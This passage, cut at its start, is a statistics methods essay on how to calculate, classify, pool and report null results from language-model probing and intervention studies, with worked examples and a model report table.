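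Nadaf recalculated the result with prompts as the unit of analysis and found that the interval extended beyond the band and the minimum detectable effect was larger than the band. The paper therefore calls the result "an absence, not a bounded absence". A table in its appendix still calls it an equivalence result, but it is more exactly a null result without the planned bound.

The data may still exclude a strongly useful edit, but only narrowly and on a rough calculation. A useful edit would have produced a positive difference, and the upper limit stays below 0.4 even in the worst case.

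The band was also wide. One standard deviation was about 2.5 units of log-probability, so the band extended about 1.0 unit either way. In a control experiment, Nadaf removed a different direction, tied to portraying characters, and got a difference of −0.75. Nadaf presents this as evidence that the method can produce a large effect, but −0.75 is inside the band. Passing the equivalence test would therefore not have ruled out an effect that large, even with 195 independent rows.

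### No successes in 13 attempts

When an experiment has no successes at all, there is a simple way to calculate an upper limit on the success rate. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability q, the probability that all fail is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of q at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three.

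Dutta and colleagues applied the rule of three to an experiment on models that had accepted a false answer. They replaced some of a model's internal activations to try to restore the correct answer, and this worked in none of 13 cases. The rule gives an upper limit on the success rate of 3/13, or about 23%, and the exact formula gives 21%. An intervention that works one time in ten would fail 13 times in a row about 25% of the time, so the experiment can't rule out a modest success rate. Dutta and colleagues note that the result "does not prove impossibility".

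They also tried the reverse intervention, to make models abandon correct answers, and it failed in all 13 cases too. Since neither intervention changed the answers in the intended way, these experiments don't show that the method could have worked if the theory behind it were right. More failures would lower the upper limit, to 5% after 60 and 1% after 300, but it would still apply only to this intervention.

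The same calculation applies to claims about models in general. If a researcher tests six models and detects a property in none of them, the exact upper limit on the share of models with a detectable signal is 39%. This limit assumes that the six are a random sample of models and that the test never misses a signal. Researchers usually test whichever models are available, often several from the same family.

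### Can a null result ever count as evidence of absence?

No finite study can show that an effect is exactly zero, because the true accuracy could always be slightly above 50%. Telling a true accuracy of 50.1% apart from 50% with 80% power would take about 1.5 million items, and a true accuracy of 50.01% would take 100 times as many.

But researchers rarely need to show that. Suppose a probe gets 510 out of 1,000 independent items right, and the researcher decided beforehand that a true accuracy below 60% would be too low to matter. If the true accuracy were 60%, a score this low would occur less than once in 100 million studies. The result is strong evidence that any effect is smaller than the one the researcher cared about. Someone who needs to rule out a true accuracy of 53% can reasonably ask for more items, but the result is still informative.

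The bound applies to the trained probe, at its layer and position, on new items of the kind tested. Extending it to every linear probe at that layer requires evidence that the training set was large enough, such as a test showing that the full procedure can detect a planted signal. Extending it to other kinds of sentences requires testing the probe on a representative sample of them. A narrow interval from 1,000 sentences about paintings doesn't limit how well the probe would do on sentences about dreams.

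Even the 20-item painting study rules out near-perfect decoding by that probe, because its upper limit is 88%. Almost every accuracy that would count as moderate decoding of the colour remains possible.

Pooling small null results can also reveal an effect or rule out a large one. Suppose five researchers run the painting study with the same trained probe and 20 new items each, and the probe gets 14 right each time. All five would report a null result, and a reader who counted those reports might conclude that the colour was probably absent. But the probe got 70 out of 100 right overall, which has a one-sided p-value of 0.00004. If the five scores had totalled 52 instead, the combined interval would have excluded any accuracy above 62%, which no single study with a score near 50% could have done.

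## How should a null be reported so that it can be revisited or retired?

Readers can pool the five painting studies only if each report gives the number of correct answers. If the reports say only that the colour was "not decodable", readers can't tell that the probe got 70 out of 100 right. Readers also need to know how much they can conclude from a null result, which a researcher can indicate by giving the result one of four statuses.

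### Four statuses

| Status | Test | What later researchers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | The positive control failed, or the minimum detectable effect is larger than any plausible effect | Change the design before testing again |
| Open | The procedure works, but the interval includes both no effect and the smallest effect that matters | Test more items, or pool the result with others |
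| Bounded absence | The procedure works, and the interval excludes every effect above a limit chosen in advance | Cite it as evidence against effects above that limit |
| Retired | Someone found a fault in the result, or a better test of the same question replaced it | Cite it only as history |

The researcher should check the positive control before looking at the interval, because a narrow interval from a broken procedure rules nothing out. Jisun followed this order when asking six volunteers whether they noticed changes in a model's empathy. As a positive control, the volunteers first ranked pairs of replies with known differences. They couldn't do so reliably, so Jisun called the empathy result "uninterpretable as a null".

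A working procedure can still be too insensitive to detect a real effect. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) compares minimum detectable effects with the largest improvement possible. The study measured how well markets of AI agents combine information, and found that prompting the agents to act strategically made no significant difference. In the hardest markets, the typical error was 0.69 on a logarithmic scale and the design could detect a change of 0.36, so the null result was informative. In somewhat easier markets, the typical error was 0.28 and the minimum detectable effect was 0.38, so even a prompt that removed the error entirely could easily have gone undetected.

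Passing a positive control doesn't prevent this problem. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026) describes a null result in physiological recordings. All the controls passed, but a later power calculation showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect in an individual.

Researchers can retire a null result whatever its earlier status, but the reason should apply equally to a positive result. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of memory in robot-control models, lists its excluded and superseded studies in a table, with the reason and consequence for each. One early comparison couldn't detect an effect of a few points, so a test with 690 pairs replaced it. Another had gaps in its records, so its verdict was "retired" and its data weren't pooled. Negative results from preregistered studies remained in the paper. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu,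 Raff and Zhang (2026) withdrew an earlier null result on whether rewording changes models' judgements of factual accuracy. They did so because it came from three models by one vendor and a test of 24 models didn't support it.

A researcher can also decide in advance what result would make them withdraw a claim. Kwon predicted that AI code reviewers would find more defects if they could see one another's findings, and wrote down that the claim would be withdrawn if they did about as well with the findings hidden. They did, so Kwon withdrew it. The data didn't show that the two versions were equally good, but a researcher can withdraw a claim just because the evidence doesn't support it.

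### The search for an unchosen path

Sion's study of unchosen paths reports several null results on one question. The model, Gemma-4-31B, read the rules of a small symbolic world and chose between two actions. On the branch it didn't choose, one of two states led to a reward and the other to a dead end. Each world had a twin in which the two states swapped roles. The probe had to identify the state that led to the reward from the model's hidden state just before its answer.

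The probe also received the hidden states at the candidates' names in the prompt. In "late" pairs, the rules that differed between the twins came after those names, so these states were identical in both twins. A probe that relied only on them and on the model's choice could not score above 50% on these pairs.

In the first run, the probe scored 0.479 on late pairs (p = 0.75). The positive control was to identify the first state on the chosen branch from 12 candidates, where chance accuracy was 0.08. Sion had required an accuracy of 0.80 on this control but got 0.399, and so classified the null result as inconclusive.

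Sion then looked for the fault. The first run had used layer 56, which Sion had selected from scores that were all close to chance. At layer 40, the control reached an accuracy of 0.752 with 852 worlds in the training set. Its accuracy was also still rising with the size of the training set, having been 0.394 with about 218 worlds and 0.621 with 421.

For the second run, Sion recorded 3,000 more worlds and trained on 700 families of related worlds. Sion chose the layer by its score on the control in 100 new families, which avoids inflating the score for the unchosen path, and tested on another 200. The control now scored 0.886, and a second control, the continuation of the chosen branch, scored 0.756. The late unchosen continuation scored 0.521 (interval 0.480 to 0.557, with 141 families contributing).

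Sion closed this part of the study as "exploratory complete" and reported the unchosen continuation as "not detected". This wording fits the evidence but omits the most useful result, that the interval excludes accuracies above about 56%. If Sion had decided beforehand that only accuracies of 60% or more would matter, the result would be a bounded absence for this probe, layer and type of pair, but without such a threshold it remains open.

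The procedure can detect a strong signal, but nobody has shown that it would detect a weak one. The chosen continuation is the control closer to the target, and the probe scored 0.756 on it, but that score includes pairs in which the states at the candidates' names could help the probe. Accuracy was 0.712 in the 26 families where those states couldn't help, though Sion selected that subset after seeing the data.

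Sion considered a final test with about 600 new families and declined to run it, because it would have had only about 35% power to detect an effect of 2 points. That is a good reason not to run a 600-family test for an effect of that size. It isn't a reason to stop, because the same figures imply that about 1,900 families would give 80% power:

600 × (2.80 / 1.57)² ≈ 1,900

With 600 families, a 2-point effect would be 1.57 standard errors above zero, whereas 80% power at Sion's one-sided 2.5% level requires 2.80. At five worlds per family, the larger sample would require recording about 9,500 worlds. Sion had recorded 4,800 worlds for less than a dollar in earlier parts of the study, so cost was probably not an obstacle.

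The 2-point effect also came from the observed score of 0.521, not from a judgment about the smallest effect that would matter. If that smallest effect was 5 points, the 600-family test would have had about 97% power to detect it. If the probe was only guessing, the test's interval would have been about ±2.5 points and would usually have excluded a score of 55%. Sion worried that readers would treat a null result from a weakly sensitive test as a general refutation, but reporting the interval would have reduced that risk.

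An earlier part of the study shows that a null result can be uninformative even with enough items. Sion registered a test that required at least 180 pairs of worlds and used 293. The probe got both worlds right in 2.0% of pairs, compared with 2.8% for independent guesses. Sion later found that this version of the probe couldn't reliably identify even states explicitly named in the prompt. The registered verdict that the probe failed its criterion still stands, but it provides almost no evidence about the model.

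### Revised verdicts and a cancelled rerun

Reblitz-Richardson's calibration preprint lists its revisions as dated amendments, one series of which concerns what refusal depends on in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. Reblitz-Richardson replaced the model's states for one prompt with those from a matched prompt, either in full or only within the moral subspace, and measured the change in refusal. Although these experiments intervene on the states rather than measure probe accuracy, the number of pairs limits them in the same way.

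With 11 pairs, the verdict was that refusal depends on features outside the moral subspace, because one replacement's effect exceeded its minimum detectable effect and another's did not. That reasoning mistakenly compared significance instead of effects. With 23 pairs, Reblitz-Richardson compared the effects directly. The full replacement lowered refusal by 0.083 and the restricted one by 0.028, about a third as much, so the verdict changed to partial transfer.

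That verdict also changed after a further analysis of the same 23 pairs. When the restricted replacement covered 16 dimensions, it reproduced 66% of the full effect on moral judgement but only 27% of the full effect on refusal. After Reblitz-Richardson added 19 new pairs, for a total of 42, the figure was 24% for refusal, with an interval from 13% to 41%, and still 66% for judgement.

Reblitz-Richardson treats the 42 pairs as the main result. The full set gives a more precise estimate, but 23 of the pairs had suggested the verdict, so they can't test it independently. Only the 19 new pairs provide an independent test, and their result was indeterminate, although the difference went in the same direction. Readers can see this only because the paper reports the new pairs separately. The project also keeps a register of superseded claims beside their replacements, so that nobody reuses the old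 numbers as findings.

The same preprint describes the futility calculation behind the cancelled rerun on Llama. It estimated whether any feasible number of items could settle whether the replacement transferred a smaller share of the effect for refusal than for moral judgement. For OLMo, with 42 pairs, the interval for this comparison ran from −0.07 to 0.39. For Llama it ran from −2.3 to 4.9, about 16 times as wide. Matching OLMo's precision on Llama would therefore take roughly 16², or about 250, times as many pairs.

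Even that estimate is optimistic. Llama's refusal rate was already near its ceiling, so the comparison divides by a number close to zero and gives unstable results. In Sion's study, about three times as many families as planned would have been enough, so the question was still open. The experiment on Llama was uninformative and needed a different design.

### What the report should contain

| Entry | Later use |
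|---|---|
| Number of independent items per class, in training and in testing | Recalculate power and check for a shortage of training items |
| Prediction, score and source of every test item | Group related rows, pair a new probe with the old one, pool studies |
| Interval, and the smallest effect that matters | Decide whether the null is open or bounded, or apply a stricter limit |
| Minimum detectable effect | Judge the design separately from its result and plan the next study |
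| Positive control, with its score and pass mark | Check whether the procedure could detect a property of similar difficulty |
| All layers, positions and probes tried, and when the researcher chose them | Correct for the search and see what nobody has tested |
| Exact model version, prompt format and numerical precision | Record the same states again and rule out a change in the model |
| Condition that would reopen the question | Start a new test without first debating whether the old one was enough |

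The minimum detectable effect has to be calculated for the analysis that was run. *Outcome Monitors* (2026), a study of how AI agents recover from tool failures, lists this effect beside each of six null results, with values from 17 to 23 points, and warns against reading the nulls as equivalence. The table gives 17 points for one comparison with 114 pairs, but the interval for the difference runs from −5.3 to 5.3 points, which implies a minimum detectable effect of about 7.5. A formula for two separate groups would give a figure close to 17, so the calculation probably ignored the pairing. A reader who relied on the 17-point figure would miss that the data exclude a 10-point difference.

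Saved predictions are especially useful when the model's output is partly random. Asjad reran a study of decompiled code on identical inputs and reached the same conclusions, but the smallest effect the rerun could detect was 44% larger. Without the original outputs, nobody could tell how much of such a change came from the items and how much from the new run.

Researchers should also record when they changed the plan, so that readers can separate predictions from discoveries. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), the companion to the calibration preprint, gives a date for each change to the analysis, and each change was added to a public repository before the recalculation it allowed.

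In the reopening condition, researchers should specify a test and what each result would mean, including a result that would count against the hypothesis. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, registered in advance that a near-chance score from a probe for fabricated citations would count as a failure to transfer between tasks, not as evidence that the model had no internal signal of fabrication. That rule prevents an overclaim, but it also means no score from this probe could count against such a signal. Sion argues that a sensitive and well-powered null result must be able to constrain a hypothesis.

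### Testing again as items accumulate

If a probe gets 14 of 20 items right, a researcher who then collects 20 more items and tests all 40 together has a 25% chance of reporting p < 0.05 even if the probe is only guessing. That is the chance of guessing at least 12 of the new items correctly, which would bring the total to 26 out of 40, enough for significance at the 5% level.

One extension does little harm across many studies, because a guessing probe scores exactly 14 out of 20 less than 4% of the time. The harm grows with the number of tests. If a researcher tests at the two-sided 5% level at five equally spaced points during data collection and stops at the first significant result, the false positive rate is about 14%. With ten tests it is about 19%, and with no limit on the number of tests, a significant result is eventually certain. Stopping when a result looks promising also exaggerates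 the effect, and an early result can disappear with more data, as Asjad's result on type prefixes did.

The simplest remedy is to use the first 20 items only to decide whether to continue, and then to run the test on new items alone. This wastes some data but keeps the false positive rate at its stated level, however the researcher made the decision.

A researcher who registers a stopping rule can keep all the data, as long as the decision to continue doesn't depend on the result. For example, the rule can be to stop collecting data when the design reaches 80% power for a stated effect. Naboulsi tested whether later stages of training increase fabricated citations most where the temptation is greatest. With 12 model checkpoints, the test had 73% power and the result was null. Naboulsi then added three more registered checkpoints, which raised power to 83%, and the result was null again. An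 extension like this keeps the false positive rate at its stated level only if the researcher would also have made it after a significant result.

Sequential tests let the researcher stop early based on the results so far. One version uses a stricter p-value threshold for each test, such as about 0.016 for five equally spaced tests, which keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%. Another version uses the likelihood ratio, which the researcher can check after every item. If the probe is guessing, the likelihood ratio for an accuracy of 0.70 against 0.50 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

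For the painting probe, the ratio after 20 items is 5.2. Each further right answer multiplies it by 1.4 and each wrong one by 0.6, so five right answers in a row would take it past 20. The researcher can also stop in favour of chance when the ratio falls to 1/20. If the true accuracy is either 0.70 or 0.50, this procedure takes about 35 items on average, while a fixed test with similar error rates takes about 60. The researcher has to plan the procedure before testing the first item, because switching to it after a fixed test narrowly misses significance is another way of choosing the test by its result.

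### Pooling null results

Adding up the right answers, as in the five painting studies, works when every study uses the same probe. When the probes or models differ, the usual method is a weighted average of the accuracies:

pooled accuracy = Σ wᵢaᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1 / (standard error of study i)²

Suppose probes in three independent studies classify 30 of 50, 57 of 100 and 110 of 200 examples correctly. The one-sided p-values are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.09, so all three studies report a null result. The pooled accuracy is 56%, with a p-value of about 0.01.

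An average across models can be misleading if a property is decodable in one model but not in another. Researchers often check for this with I², an estimate of the share of variation between results that comes from real differences rather than sampling error. *Context Compression Is Not One Thing* (2026), a study of ways to shorten prompts, fixed its pooling method and a rule for I² above 75% in advance. The rule was never applied, but I² is very imprecise with only a few studies.

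The pool should include null results that are uninformative only because the study was small. Their scores are unbiased, and the weights already allow for their imprecision. Results from a procedure that failed its positive control should stay out, whether they are high or low. For example, averaging Sion's first score of 0.479 with the later 0.521 would give exactly 0.50, but the first score should be excluded because it came from a probe that couldn't detect even much simpler information.

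Unpublished null results distort the pool more seriously. Suppose many researchers run 20-item tests and publish only significant scores. The published scores will average 78% if the true accuracy is 60%, and 77% if every probe performs at chance. A reader who sees only the published scores could hardly tell the two cases apart. The number of unpublished nulls would differ, with about 7 for every positive in the first case and about 47 in the second.

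Pooling only the studies that reported a null result is also misleading. If the true accuracy is 70%, those studies will average 63%.

A complete list of planned studies shows readers what is missing. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) lists all 47 designs that the project registered and where to find each one. Two of these studies were never run. When the project first checked its own reporting, it could account for only 10 of the 44 designs registered by then.

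### A report for the painting study

The table shows a completed report for the painting study, with invented details where the earlier examples gave none. The researcher had decided beforehand that a true accuracy of 60% or higher would matter.

| Entry | Painting study |
|---|---|
| Status | Open |
| Items | 80 for training (41 blue, 39 green) and 20 for testing (11 blue, 9 green), one row per item |
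| Result | 14 of 20 right, one-sided p = 0.058 |
| 95% interval | 0.46 to 0.88, which includes both 50% and 60% |
| Minimum detectable effect | True accuracy of 0.80; power is 42% at 0.70 and 13% at 0.60 |
| Positive controls | Last colour mentioned, 18 of 20; order of the scenes, 17 of 20; pass mark 15 |
| Layers and probes | One linear probe with a ridge penalty, at layer 16 of 32 and the final "girl", all chosen in advance |
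| Model | Name, revision, prompt text and 16-bit precision, stored with the hidden states |
| Predictions | One file with the label, prediction and score for each test item |
| Reopen if | Someone tests the same probe on 160 new items, or trains a new one on at least 1,000 |
| Retire if | Someone finds an error in the labels or the token position, or completes the 160-item test |

With 160 new items, the test would have about 81% power to detect a true accuracy of 60%, and about the same chance of ruling out that accuracy if the probe is guessing. The researcher can state in advance what each score would mean. If the probe gets 91 or more items right, the colour is decodable. If it gets 85 or fewer right, the result is a bounded absence, because it excludes a true accuracy of 60% or higher for this probe. A score from 86 to 90 is inconclusive.

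An abstract can report the same null result in two sentences: "A linear probe at layer 16 labelled 14 of 20 new items correctly (95% interval 0.46 to 0.88). The test reached 80% power only for true accuracies of 0.80 or higher, so the result does not show whether the colour is decodable."
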